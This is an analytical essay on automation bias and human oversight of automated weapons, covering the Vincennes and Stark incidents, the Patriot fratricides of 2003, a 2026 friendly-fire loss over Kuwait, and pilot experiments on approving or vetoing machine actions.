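Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and that its makers had never claimed it could. The crew did trust the information on the screen too much, but a crew member had entered it. These facts undermine a popular version of the story, in which the crew trusted a computer that had identified the aircraft as a fighter.

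One officer questioned the label. He stood up and told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air traffic, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The operator who reported the F-14 had checked the airline schedules in the room when the track first appeared, but Flight 655 was late.

Crowe argued that the F-14 label was not critical, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft the same way. That may be true under the rules of engagement, but Crowe underestimated the label's effect on the crew. Officers who think an aircraft is unidentified have a reason to keep looking for evidence that it is civilian, but once they think it is an F-14, they are more likely to look only for signs that it is attacking.

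### Why nobody answered the warnings

According to the investigation's summary, Vincennes broadcast five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. The crew treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostile intent.

Airliners do not normally listen to the military frequency. The ships' crews had learned in their briefing on arrival in the Gulf that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on it. Only the four warnings on the international frequency had a realistic chance of reaching the pilots, and Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not monitoring that frequency either, because they were busy with the climb and air traffic control.

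Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have known they were for him. The warnings described an unidentified aircraft by its course, speed and position or altitude, but did not give its transponder code. The ship could also aim a fire-control radar at an aircraft as a warning, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect this.

Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight followed another US warship's instruction to turn and immediately came close to colliding with a second civilian aircraft.

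Recent experience probably made the silence seem more suspicious than it was. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. But ships mainly challenge aircraft that already look military, so these figures are a poor guide to the mix of traffic leaving Bandar Abbas. Ten civilian flights were due to leave there that day, while the F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. But the patrols on the previous two mornings had begun at around 07:00 UTC, so the timing was also consistent with a fighter.

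### Reports of a descent that never happened

Rogers received correct information about the aircraft's range and altitude until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer passing reports over an internal voice circuit, began to report that it was descending. Fogarty concluded that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire.

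The airliner was climbing the whole time. Aegis recorded this correctly from its own radar and from the altitude the aircraft's transponder was sending. The coordinator's console would have shown the altitude rising while he reported that it was falling.

Fogarty gave several possible explanations. The coordinator may have swapped the range and altitude figures, or may have given only ranges, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and others may have mistaken them for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story unconsciously changes or rejects evidence that does not fit. This would resemble an extreme form of the neglect of contrary evidence seen in automation bias, but here the crew's mistaken belief came from people and the contrary evidence came from the machine.

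The crew may also have read another aircraft's speed because of a change in track numbers. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number USS Sides was using. A British warship soon assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft about 110 miles away, and someone on Vincennes briefly selected that track. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although its speed was about 380. The similarity is suggestive, but Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks in the data link, and memories of the event were unreliable in other ways. One controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only as it fell after the missiles hit it.

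Even the timing of the reports is uncertain. The coordinator remembered first reporting a descent at 11 miles. According to the ranges on the data tapes, the aircraft reached that distance a few seconds after Rogers turned the key. The ranges are rounded, so this is weak evidence against Fogarty's 20 to 30 seconds, but it leaves some doubt about whether the reports affected the decision.

If the reports did come first, there was enough time to check them. The officer Rogers trusted most on air defence sat beside him at a console that showed the aircraft's altitude. He could have checked it in a second or two, but instead he passed on the reports, later explaining that he had "no reason to doubt them". Crist criticized this officer, who was also reporting to headquarters by radio on both the air and surface battles.

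Rogers ran his team using what Crist called "command by negation", which is management by exception applied to people. This saved him time, but it meant that he approved a missile launch based largely on reports he had not checked, while his display was still set up for another fight.

### Who ordered the launch

The published parts of the investigation do not name the Aegis mode, but they make Auto-Special very unlikely. The data tapes recorded each button the weapons operators pressed, and the launch depended on several of those presses. The sequence also shows how clumsy approving a launch can be under pressure.

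One operator tried more than 20 times to have the system assign a radar to guide the missiles, but it could not do so until the officer in charge of the air-defence console completed an authorisation. That officer, whom Crist described as inexperienced, kept pressing "engage" or "assign" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. He selected the Standard missile three seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. The first operator then assigned the guidance radar, got spoken confirmation of the order, and pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The missile launched three seconds later.

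According to P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009), Aegis was in a semi-automatic mode that day, which fits this sequence. Whatever the exact setting, it was management by consent. Someone could have tried to stop the launch in the 17 seconds after the captain's order, but by then everyone involved was working to fire the missile.

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. This is a good argument for showing captains that data more clearly, but a weaker one for letting Aegis decide, because the system would have acted on rules and labels that people had supplied. Aegis would not have fired on Flight 655 under a rule to attack only high, fast aircraft, but it would have shot the plane down, perhaps sooner than Rogers did, under a rule to attack any assumed enemy within 15 miles.

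### Whether the captain acted reasonably

Crowe concluded that, given what Rogers believed, he had "no other prudent or responsible course". An unidentified aircraft had taken off from a military airfield during a battle and was flying straight towards him without answering. Crowe argued that a captain in combat has to rely on his team and cannot resolve every contradiction before he acts. The U.S. Department of Defense approved the findings, which blamed no one in the Navy for negligence and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

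Crowe thought the reported descent was unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision to fire, because an aircraft 9 miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view is more persuasive if that report arrived before Rogers decided. Rogers had been holding fire since the aircraft was 20 miles away, and the supposed descent was one of the few new pieces of information he received after that.

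The best-known criticism came from David Carlson, who commanded USS Sides about 18 miles away and had watched the same aircraft. He had judged that it was no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. Some of his crew had identified it as a commercial flight. Carlson argued in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that Vincennes had been too aggressive and that Iranian forces had not behaved threateningly in the month before the shootdown.

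Carlson's judgement shows that someone could weigh the evidence without concluding that the aircraft was attacking. But his decision was easier, because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and his crew was not fighting gunboats.

In "Sea of Lies", a 1992 *Newsweek* article, John Barry and Roger Charles argued that Vincennes had gone looking for a fight with the gunboats and that the Navy had concealed the ship's presence in Iranian waters. Crowe told Congress that year that there had been no cover-up. The investigation did find that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the battle. The rules of engagement allowed this in pursuit of boats that had attacked and remained an imminent threat. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the gunboats still posed such a threat.

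This criticism also bears on how much time the crew had to decide. At 380 knots, an aircraft takes just under six minutes to fly from 47 miles away to 10. From 150 miles it would take about 22. Aegis gets much of its warning time from its long-range radar, and Crowe acknowledged that a ship close to an enemy airfield loses much of that advantage. Rogers may have acted reasonably in his last minute but contributed to the shortage of time by fighting where he did.

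### USS Stark and the opposite error

Fourteen months earlier, on the evening of 17 May 1987, the crew of the American frigate USS Stark waited too long to respond to an Iraqi aircraft in the Gulf. The aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the ship and killed 37 of its crew. Iraq, which was not hostile to the United States at the time, called the attack a mistake.

Stark did not have Aegis, but its crew had known about the aircraft well before the aircraft fired. The captain had left the combat information centre, and the officer in charge there did not expect an Iraqi aircraft to attack. The crew first challenged the aircraft by radio at about the time it was launching its missiles. It launched the first from a little over 20 miles away, so the missile needed only about two minutes to reach the ship.

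Stark also had a rapid-firing gun called Phalanx. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, describes it as the final defence against anti-ship missiles, with both automatic and manual modes. In automatic mode, Phalanx could attack incoming missiles without human approval, but someone had to turn that mode on. On Stark it was on standby and did not fire.

The Navy blamed Stark's captain for failing to defend his ship and relieved him of command. It also gave its commanders revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed the attack on Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire. A captain in Rogers's position knew that Stark's captain had lost his command after giving an approaching aircraft the benefit of the doubt.

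A simple calculation shows how strongly the right decision depends on what the captain expects an attack to do. Suppose an aircraft is either an attacker that will kill 37 people if the ship holds fire, as on Stark, or an airliner with 290 people aboard. Let p be the probability that it is an attacker. Firing costs fewer lives on average only if

37p > 290(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 89%. If the attack would instead kill 300 people, the threshold falls to about 49%.

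The Navy's rules lowered the threshold for firing by making defense of the ship the captain's primary responsibility, and they did not require captains to weigh lives in this way. The calculation also leaves out harmless military aircraft and the chance that an attack might miss. But it does show that, without better evidence, encouraging captains to fire earlier would prevent some attacks like the one on Stark only by causing more mistakes like the one Vincennes made.

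### Better displays and research on stress

Crowe recommended several ways to give captains better evidence. The large screens on Vincennes could show an aircraft's identity, course and speed, but to see its altitude change, an officer had to look away at a smaller display and read a number. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and to separate vital information from the rest so that officers would not have to keep switching between displays. He also wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm any important report that arrived just before the captain fired.

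Crist proposed that the Navy study how stress affects the crews of complex warships. The Office of Naval Research later funded the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, which ran for much of the 1990s. Its researchers studied how experienced officers made decisions, then designed displays and training to suit them.

George Kaempf, Gary Klein and colleagues found in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996) that officers seldom compared a list of options. They spent most of their effort working out what was happening, usually by matching what they saw to a familiar pattern, and the response tended to follow from that pattern. This is fast, and it works well when the pattern is right. The crew of the Vincennes matched what they saw to an F-14 attack and interpreted almost everything that followed accordingly.

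The programme therefore built a prototype display that plotted each aircraft's recent altitude and range and listed the evidence for and against different explanations of its behaviour. Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues described tests with eight experienced Navy teams in the book *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998). Teams that used the prototype alongside their normal displays needed fewer conversations to clarify what was happening, identified more of the critical aircraft early, and took more defensive actions against real threats. The test was small and took place in a simulator, but the result suggests that a better display can reduce the risk of a crew failing to defend its ship, as the Stark's did, without simply making crews quicker to shoot.

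Training also helped. Teams in the programme learned to recognise signs of stress in one another and to volunteer information, and they performed better in simulated battles. The crew of Vincennes did volunteer information, though. The coordinator testified that he had used every gap on the voice circuit to keep the officers informed about the aircraft. By the end he was reportedly shouting, but nobody checked his reports against the altitude on the console.

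## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, computers in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice labelled friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. The crews accepted the labels, and Patriot missiles killed three airmen. These mistakes began with the computers, unlike the one on the Vincennes, where the crew misidentified an airliner that Aegis had tracked correctly. In another incident in Iraq, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the pilot's F-16.

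The Army sent Patriot to Iraq to shoot down ballistic missiles, which it did well. But the settings and habits that suited that job left crews with little practical control when the computer was wrong.

### How a battery classifies what its radar detects

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van called the engagement control station, where the crew works. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe two main jobs in the van. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them, and the tactical control assistant helps with information about the tracks and fires the missile. Each battery answers to a battalion headquarters, which has its own control centre.

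The computer compares each track's flight profile with criteria for different kinds of threat, including *tactical ballistic missiles*, which are short-range rockets such as the Iraqi Scud, and *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radar signals. It also takes into account whether the track answers IFF queries. Coalition aircraft in Iraq could reply in Mode 4, which is encrypted, or Mode 1, a simple unencrypted code.

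The crew sees the system's classification as a symbol on a display. An aircraft misclassified as a missile gets the same symbol as a real missile, so the crew can discover the mistake only by questioning the classification.

John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). An operator can also abort a missile in flight, so a veto is still possible for a while after launch.

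Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that once a crew selects it, they have few ways to influence how the computer chooses and engages targets, other than stopping an engagement.

### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

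The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them, and the object did not respond to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence, so they fired.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started and found nothing wrong, and the navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times. But the RAF board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning.

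Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment, and the RAF board considered this a contributory factor. But the missing codes may have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than they should have. The RAF board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a better picture.

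Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The RAF board says they had about one minute. Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's programme for designing equipment around its soldiers. Neither explains how it measured the time. Both figures could be right if the track was visible for a minute but the computer classified it only a few seconds before the crew had to decide.

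With a minute to decide, the crew might have asked headquarters, even through a relay, whether any friendly aircraft were due back, but in 10 seconds they could have done little more than read the display.

The battery's mode is also uncertain. The RAF summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode. It describes the battery as "autonomous", meaning that it was operating apart from its headquarters, not that the computer could fire by itself. Hawley's 2017 account implies that the battery was in automatic mode. Even if the system had needed the crew's approval to fire, they would probably have given it, because they believed the classification.

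US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a similar conclusion in its own investigation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it blamed the IFF failure for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed the existing rules and was not negligent.

The RAF board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The summary does not state how long the crew would have had to wait, or whether they would still have had time to defend themselves against a real missile, so it is hard to judge whether waiting would have been a sensible policy.

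### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March a US Air Force F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, and hit the radar. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported Central Command's announcement that the missile had damaged the radar and caused no known American casualties.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says the F-16 pilot's side believed the Patriot battery was an enemy surface-to-air missile system. It is less clear how the Patriot computer had classified the F-16. *PATRIOTS AIM AT FRIENDLY FORCES* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery had apparently locked on and "prepared to fire".

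StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says that the system tagged the F-16 as hostile but did not launch a missile. A later StrategyPage item adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to veto a launch, however long the veto window was. But StrategyPage gives no source for this, and it does not fit easily with the claim that the battery held its fire. These accounts also don't say whether the F-16's IFF was working or how many seconds anyone had to react.

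Pilots had reason to be nervous, because Patriot had destroyed the Tornado the day before. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes Benjamin Lambeth, who reports in his history of the air war that many allied pilots thought Patriot was a greater threat than any Iraqi missile system. One shootdown can therefore make pilots quicker to attack a radar that locks on to them, which makes another friendly-fire incident more likely.

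### How readying the launchers destroyed an F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. He was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, although CBS News reported early on that he was on a bombing run. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns.

Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's control centre, which then designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. Each report made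 the others seem more credible, and the control centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley's account differs at the last step. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
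|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April the system showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so readying the launchers moved them from the bottom-left cell of the table to the bottom-right, and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

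The standby order had effectively turned management by exception into management by consent. Although this should have made the system safer, the act that gave consent was a routine preparatory step whose name did not suggest that it would launch anything. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would have done what the director expected.

The two accounts may be reconcilable. Hawley says the director's order amounted to an order to engage, so the summary may have described the order's effect instead of its wording. But if the control centre did order exactly two missiles, that is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

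Hawley and Central Command also disagree about what the radar had detected. Central Command says that the batteries mistook White's jet for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. But in 2017 he wrote that the radar had shown a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference. In this later account, the interceptor flew towards an empty point in the sky, switched on its own seeker to find the target, and found White's F/A-18 nearby.

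Hawley's later version would explain how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster ballistic missile, and Central Command's summary did not explain this. It also fits the experience of Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), he describes operators seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and American aircraft labelled as missiles. But Hawley does not give the radar data that would settle the question.

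Accounts also conflict over who was to blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, without saying which ones. Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, while a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both may be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

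The Army board faulted the director for not aborting the engagement after launch, when it believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight. A director who thought the launchers were only getting ready would have had to realise first that a missile was in the air, and then that its target was not what the display showed. The director may therefore have had very little time to veto the engagement, even though the abort control worked. Neither Hawley nor the Post reports how many seconds were available or whether White's IFF was working.

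### Two in 11, or two in 41,000

Hawley reported in 2007 that 18% of Patriot engagements were fratricides. This matches the record of US units, which made 11 engagements, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft. The count excludes the F-16 incident because the battery did not fire.

There were so few engagements that a single event changes the percentage a lot. One fewer fratricide would have made it 10%, and one more would have made it 25%. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* gives a different count, three friendly targets in 12 uses (25%), presumably because it includes the F-16.

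The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the Board considered the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. They were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but the Board thought that their short range still made them a demanding test.

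The 18% and the nine successes are compatible because they measure different things. Patriot rarely missed a real missile, but when a battery fired, there was a substantial chance that the target was a friendly aircraft.

Part of the reason is that so many friendly aircraft were in the air. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of combat that the Board examined, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. If Patriot fires at everything it classifies as a missile and never overlooks a real one, the share of its targets that are friendly depends on the number of real missiles as well as the error rate.

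| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | Real missiles | Friendly share of targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (1 in 20,500) | 9 | 18% |
| 2 (1 in 20,500) | 900 | 0.2% |
| 41 (1 in 1,000) | 9 | 82% |

A crew facing 900 incoming missiles could trust every classification and almost always be right, and people would die if it stopped to check each one. In 2003 there were nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, and the same software and trust led to the shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The Board made essentially the same criticism, saying that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

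### Hawley's explanation

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how the shootdowns had become almost inevitable. He described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when the military would accept very high risks. Patriot worked lower down, where the air was more crowded and objects were harder to classify. So when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

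In the 1991 Gulf War, semi-automatic mode was too slow against ballistic missiles, so crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. The Army was convinced afterward that automatic mode had worked well, but the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that later analyses concluded that Patriot may have missed every Scud it targeted in that war.

As the Patriot system became more automated, its operators went from running engagements to monitoring a computer that ran them. Hawley calls the first cause of the fratricides "undisciplined automation", by which he means that designers automated tasks and the Army adopted the result without enough thought about the people who would use it. Operators were supposed to handle whatever the computer could not, but the designers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them,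 or how to train operators for them.

Tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators did not learn about it in training. Instead the Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. This training encouraged automation bias, because an operator who has never seen the computer make a mistake has little reason to look for one.

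Crews also practised mainly through what an Army board criticised as "rote drills". The board concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with so little training. A drill can teach operators to respond quickly to a missile symbol, but not to question whether the symbol is right. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the battery's van and at the battalion's control centre.

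Hawley wrote in 2017 that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever authority the crew has on paper. Officials could claim that Patriot met the requirement for "positive human control" because a person was at the console, but nobody had clearly defined the requirement.

Hawley's explanation warrants some caution. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so the shootdowns vindicated him. Vane had blamed a lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation" before the study began. Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people and watched crews train, but did not compare these crews with better-trained ones in the same situations. The laboratory experiments on automation bias test that part of his argument more directly.

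Still, others reached similar conclusions independently. The RAF board found that Patriot crews learned to trust the system, and that their training had focused on general threats and neglected false alarms. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

### Whether the equipment and rules explain it better

A simpler explanation for the Tornado shootdown is that the aircraft's IFF failed. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 IFF reply would have prevented both the false classification and the missile launch. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" across the campaign, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

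IFF failure may not explain the loss of the F/A-18, however. If the batteries were tracking White's jet, an IFF reply might have alerted them that it was friendly. But if Hawley is right that interference created a false track, there was no aircraft at that position to reply, and even a perfectly working transponder might not have saved White.

Poor communications are a similarly limited explanation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly isolated, and the Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". But before the launch against the F/A-18, two batteries and a control centre were exchanging information, which made them more confident in the same mistake. Extra reports help only if they can be wrong independently. If the same kind of radar interference produced both false tracks, the second battery's report was much weaker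 evidence than it seemed.

The classification rules were also too broad. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending normally towards its base met them. The RAF board wanted much narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Such criteria would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown even if the crew had been no more sceptical. Airspace planners could also have helped by considering the Patriot batteries when they chose the route that returning aircraft had to follow.

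Hawley's explanation covers only part of what went wrong with the Tornado, and perhaps not the most useful part. Better IFF or tighter criteria would have kept the false missile symbol off the screen, which is more dependable than expecting two people to notice a mistake within a minute. His explanation is stronger for the F/A-18, because the tactical director apparently misunderstood what a basic order would do in automatic mode. It also explains why nobody stopped the computer's error in either shootdown.

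Training might not have been enough. Hawley doubts that people can watch a reliable system for long periods and still intervene well on the rare occasions when it fails. He is more pessimistic about this than the Defense Science Board, whose proposed solution depended on operators taking a larger role.

### What the Army changed, and what lasted

The first change came immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, when the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to obtain this approval, so the rule nearly took Patriot out of the war. The fratricides therefore also deprived the coalition of much of the missile defence that the Defense Science Board praised. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop, and Patriot did not fire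 again during the campaign. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

The British recommended changes for the aircraft, including a check after take-off that each aircraft's IFF was responding and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations.

The Defense Science Board's main recommendations were to fix Mode 4, improve the exchange of information between air-defence systems, and give operators more oversight of the system's major actions. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. According to Hawley, the Board wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included events they had not been briefed on.

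The Army then developed a major software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the faults the war had exposed. It also tried a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post at battalion level modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis ship. If the centre worked, it would take over firing decisions from the small crews in vans, who had too little information to make them well.

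In the operational test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had not reached the required standard, so it is hard to know how much the software contributed. But the Army's own evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

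Hawley was still fairly hopeful in 2007, because the Army planned to replace some of the drills with training in active thinking. Ten years later he gave a mixed report. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which he considered perhaps the most important change. The Army had also added oversight to the chain of command that approves engagements. Trainees now practised handling incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system about its classifications.

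But the Army had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when operators faced unscripted events they had not trained for. Hawley's judgement is informed but hard to check, since he does not give the number of incidents or compare it with earlier tests. It does suggest that the reforms prepared crews better to handle the failures of 2003 than to recognise new ones.

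### Friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

The phrase "air defences" made it seem likely that a ground-based system such as Patriot had shot down the three US F-15Es, and New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discussed the incident in connection with automated weapons. But within a day or so, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched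 3 Missiles* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the F-15s. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service had listed all three aircraft as losses to friendly fire.

If the reports about the Kuwaiti F/A-18 are right, its pilot seems to have made much the same mistake as the Patriot computers did in 2003, again in airspace where friendly aircraft and real threats were mixed together. The incident would then not be a Patriot error, and it should not count as evidence that Patriot's old faults have returned. A former fighter pilot found the mistake perplexing because an F-15E is hard to confuse with an Iranian aircraft. It was not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

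## Experiments on consent, veto and automation bias under time pressure

Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns could only guess what the same crews would have done with more time, better training or the system in a different mode. In an experiment, researchers can give the same problem to dozens of people and change one condition at a time. Several laboratories have studied this way why people accept a machine's mistakes, and whether being able to approve or veto its actions protects against them.

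### What pilots say they want

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether airline pilots notice when automation is about to do something wrong. They had already surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception or full automation, and most often gave control as the reason.

The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, when workload was high, or when the task was not critical. It makes sense to let a machine handle unimportant tasks. The other two conditions are more worrying, because a busy pilot with little time is also least able to notice and stop a bad action.

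About 78% of the pilots said automation had surprised them at some point. Many also said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. A pilot could answer "both" because nudging the controls might disconnect one system, while stopping another might take several steps.

### Approval without a check

In the simulator study, 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and the display design.

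In an invented example of the first kind of conflict, a controller tells an aircraft at 24,000 feet to cross a point 20 nautical miles ahead at 9,000 feet. Airliners need roughly three miles to lose each 1,000 feet, so the descent would take about 45 miles and the instruction is impossible to follow. A pilot with a few seconds to spare can work this out with simple arithmetic.

For the second kind, suppose the pilot selects a different runway in the flight computer. The computer makes the change but also deletes an altitude limit that the pilot entered earlier. A pilot who checks only for the new runway will find it and approve the plan. To catch the problem, the pilot would have to look for changes that nobody requested.

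The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at catching conflicts in how the automation would carry out an instruction, and were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the aircraft's systems, combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what those systems would do next.

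Requiring approval therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone checks. Suppose an operator has time to check 60% of a machine's proposals, and a check catches nine bad proposals out of ten. Under management by exception, 46% of the bad proposals go through, because the operator doesn't check 40% of them and misses a tenth of the other 60%. Under consent, only 6% go through if the operator refuses every unchecked proposal, but 46% go through if the operator approves unchecked proposals to keep up.

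Refusing every unchecked proposal would also block 40% of the good ones. In a descent, the aircraft would repeatedly miss instructions it should have followed. Consent works much better when refusing does little harm, because people can then safely refuse when they are unsure.

In the experiment, experienced pilots using equipment they knew approved actions they should have stopped. All of them worked under management by consent, so the experiment cannot show that management by exception would have been just as bad for them.

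### When controllers manage by exception

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods tried to predict what the controllers' job would be like under this system. They taught the proposed rules to four working air traffic controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot, then gave them incidents to resolve as a group.

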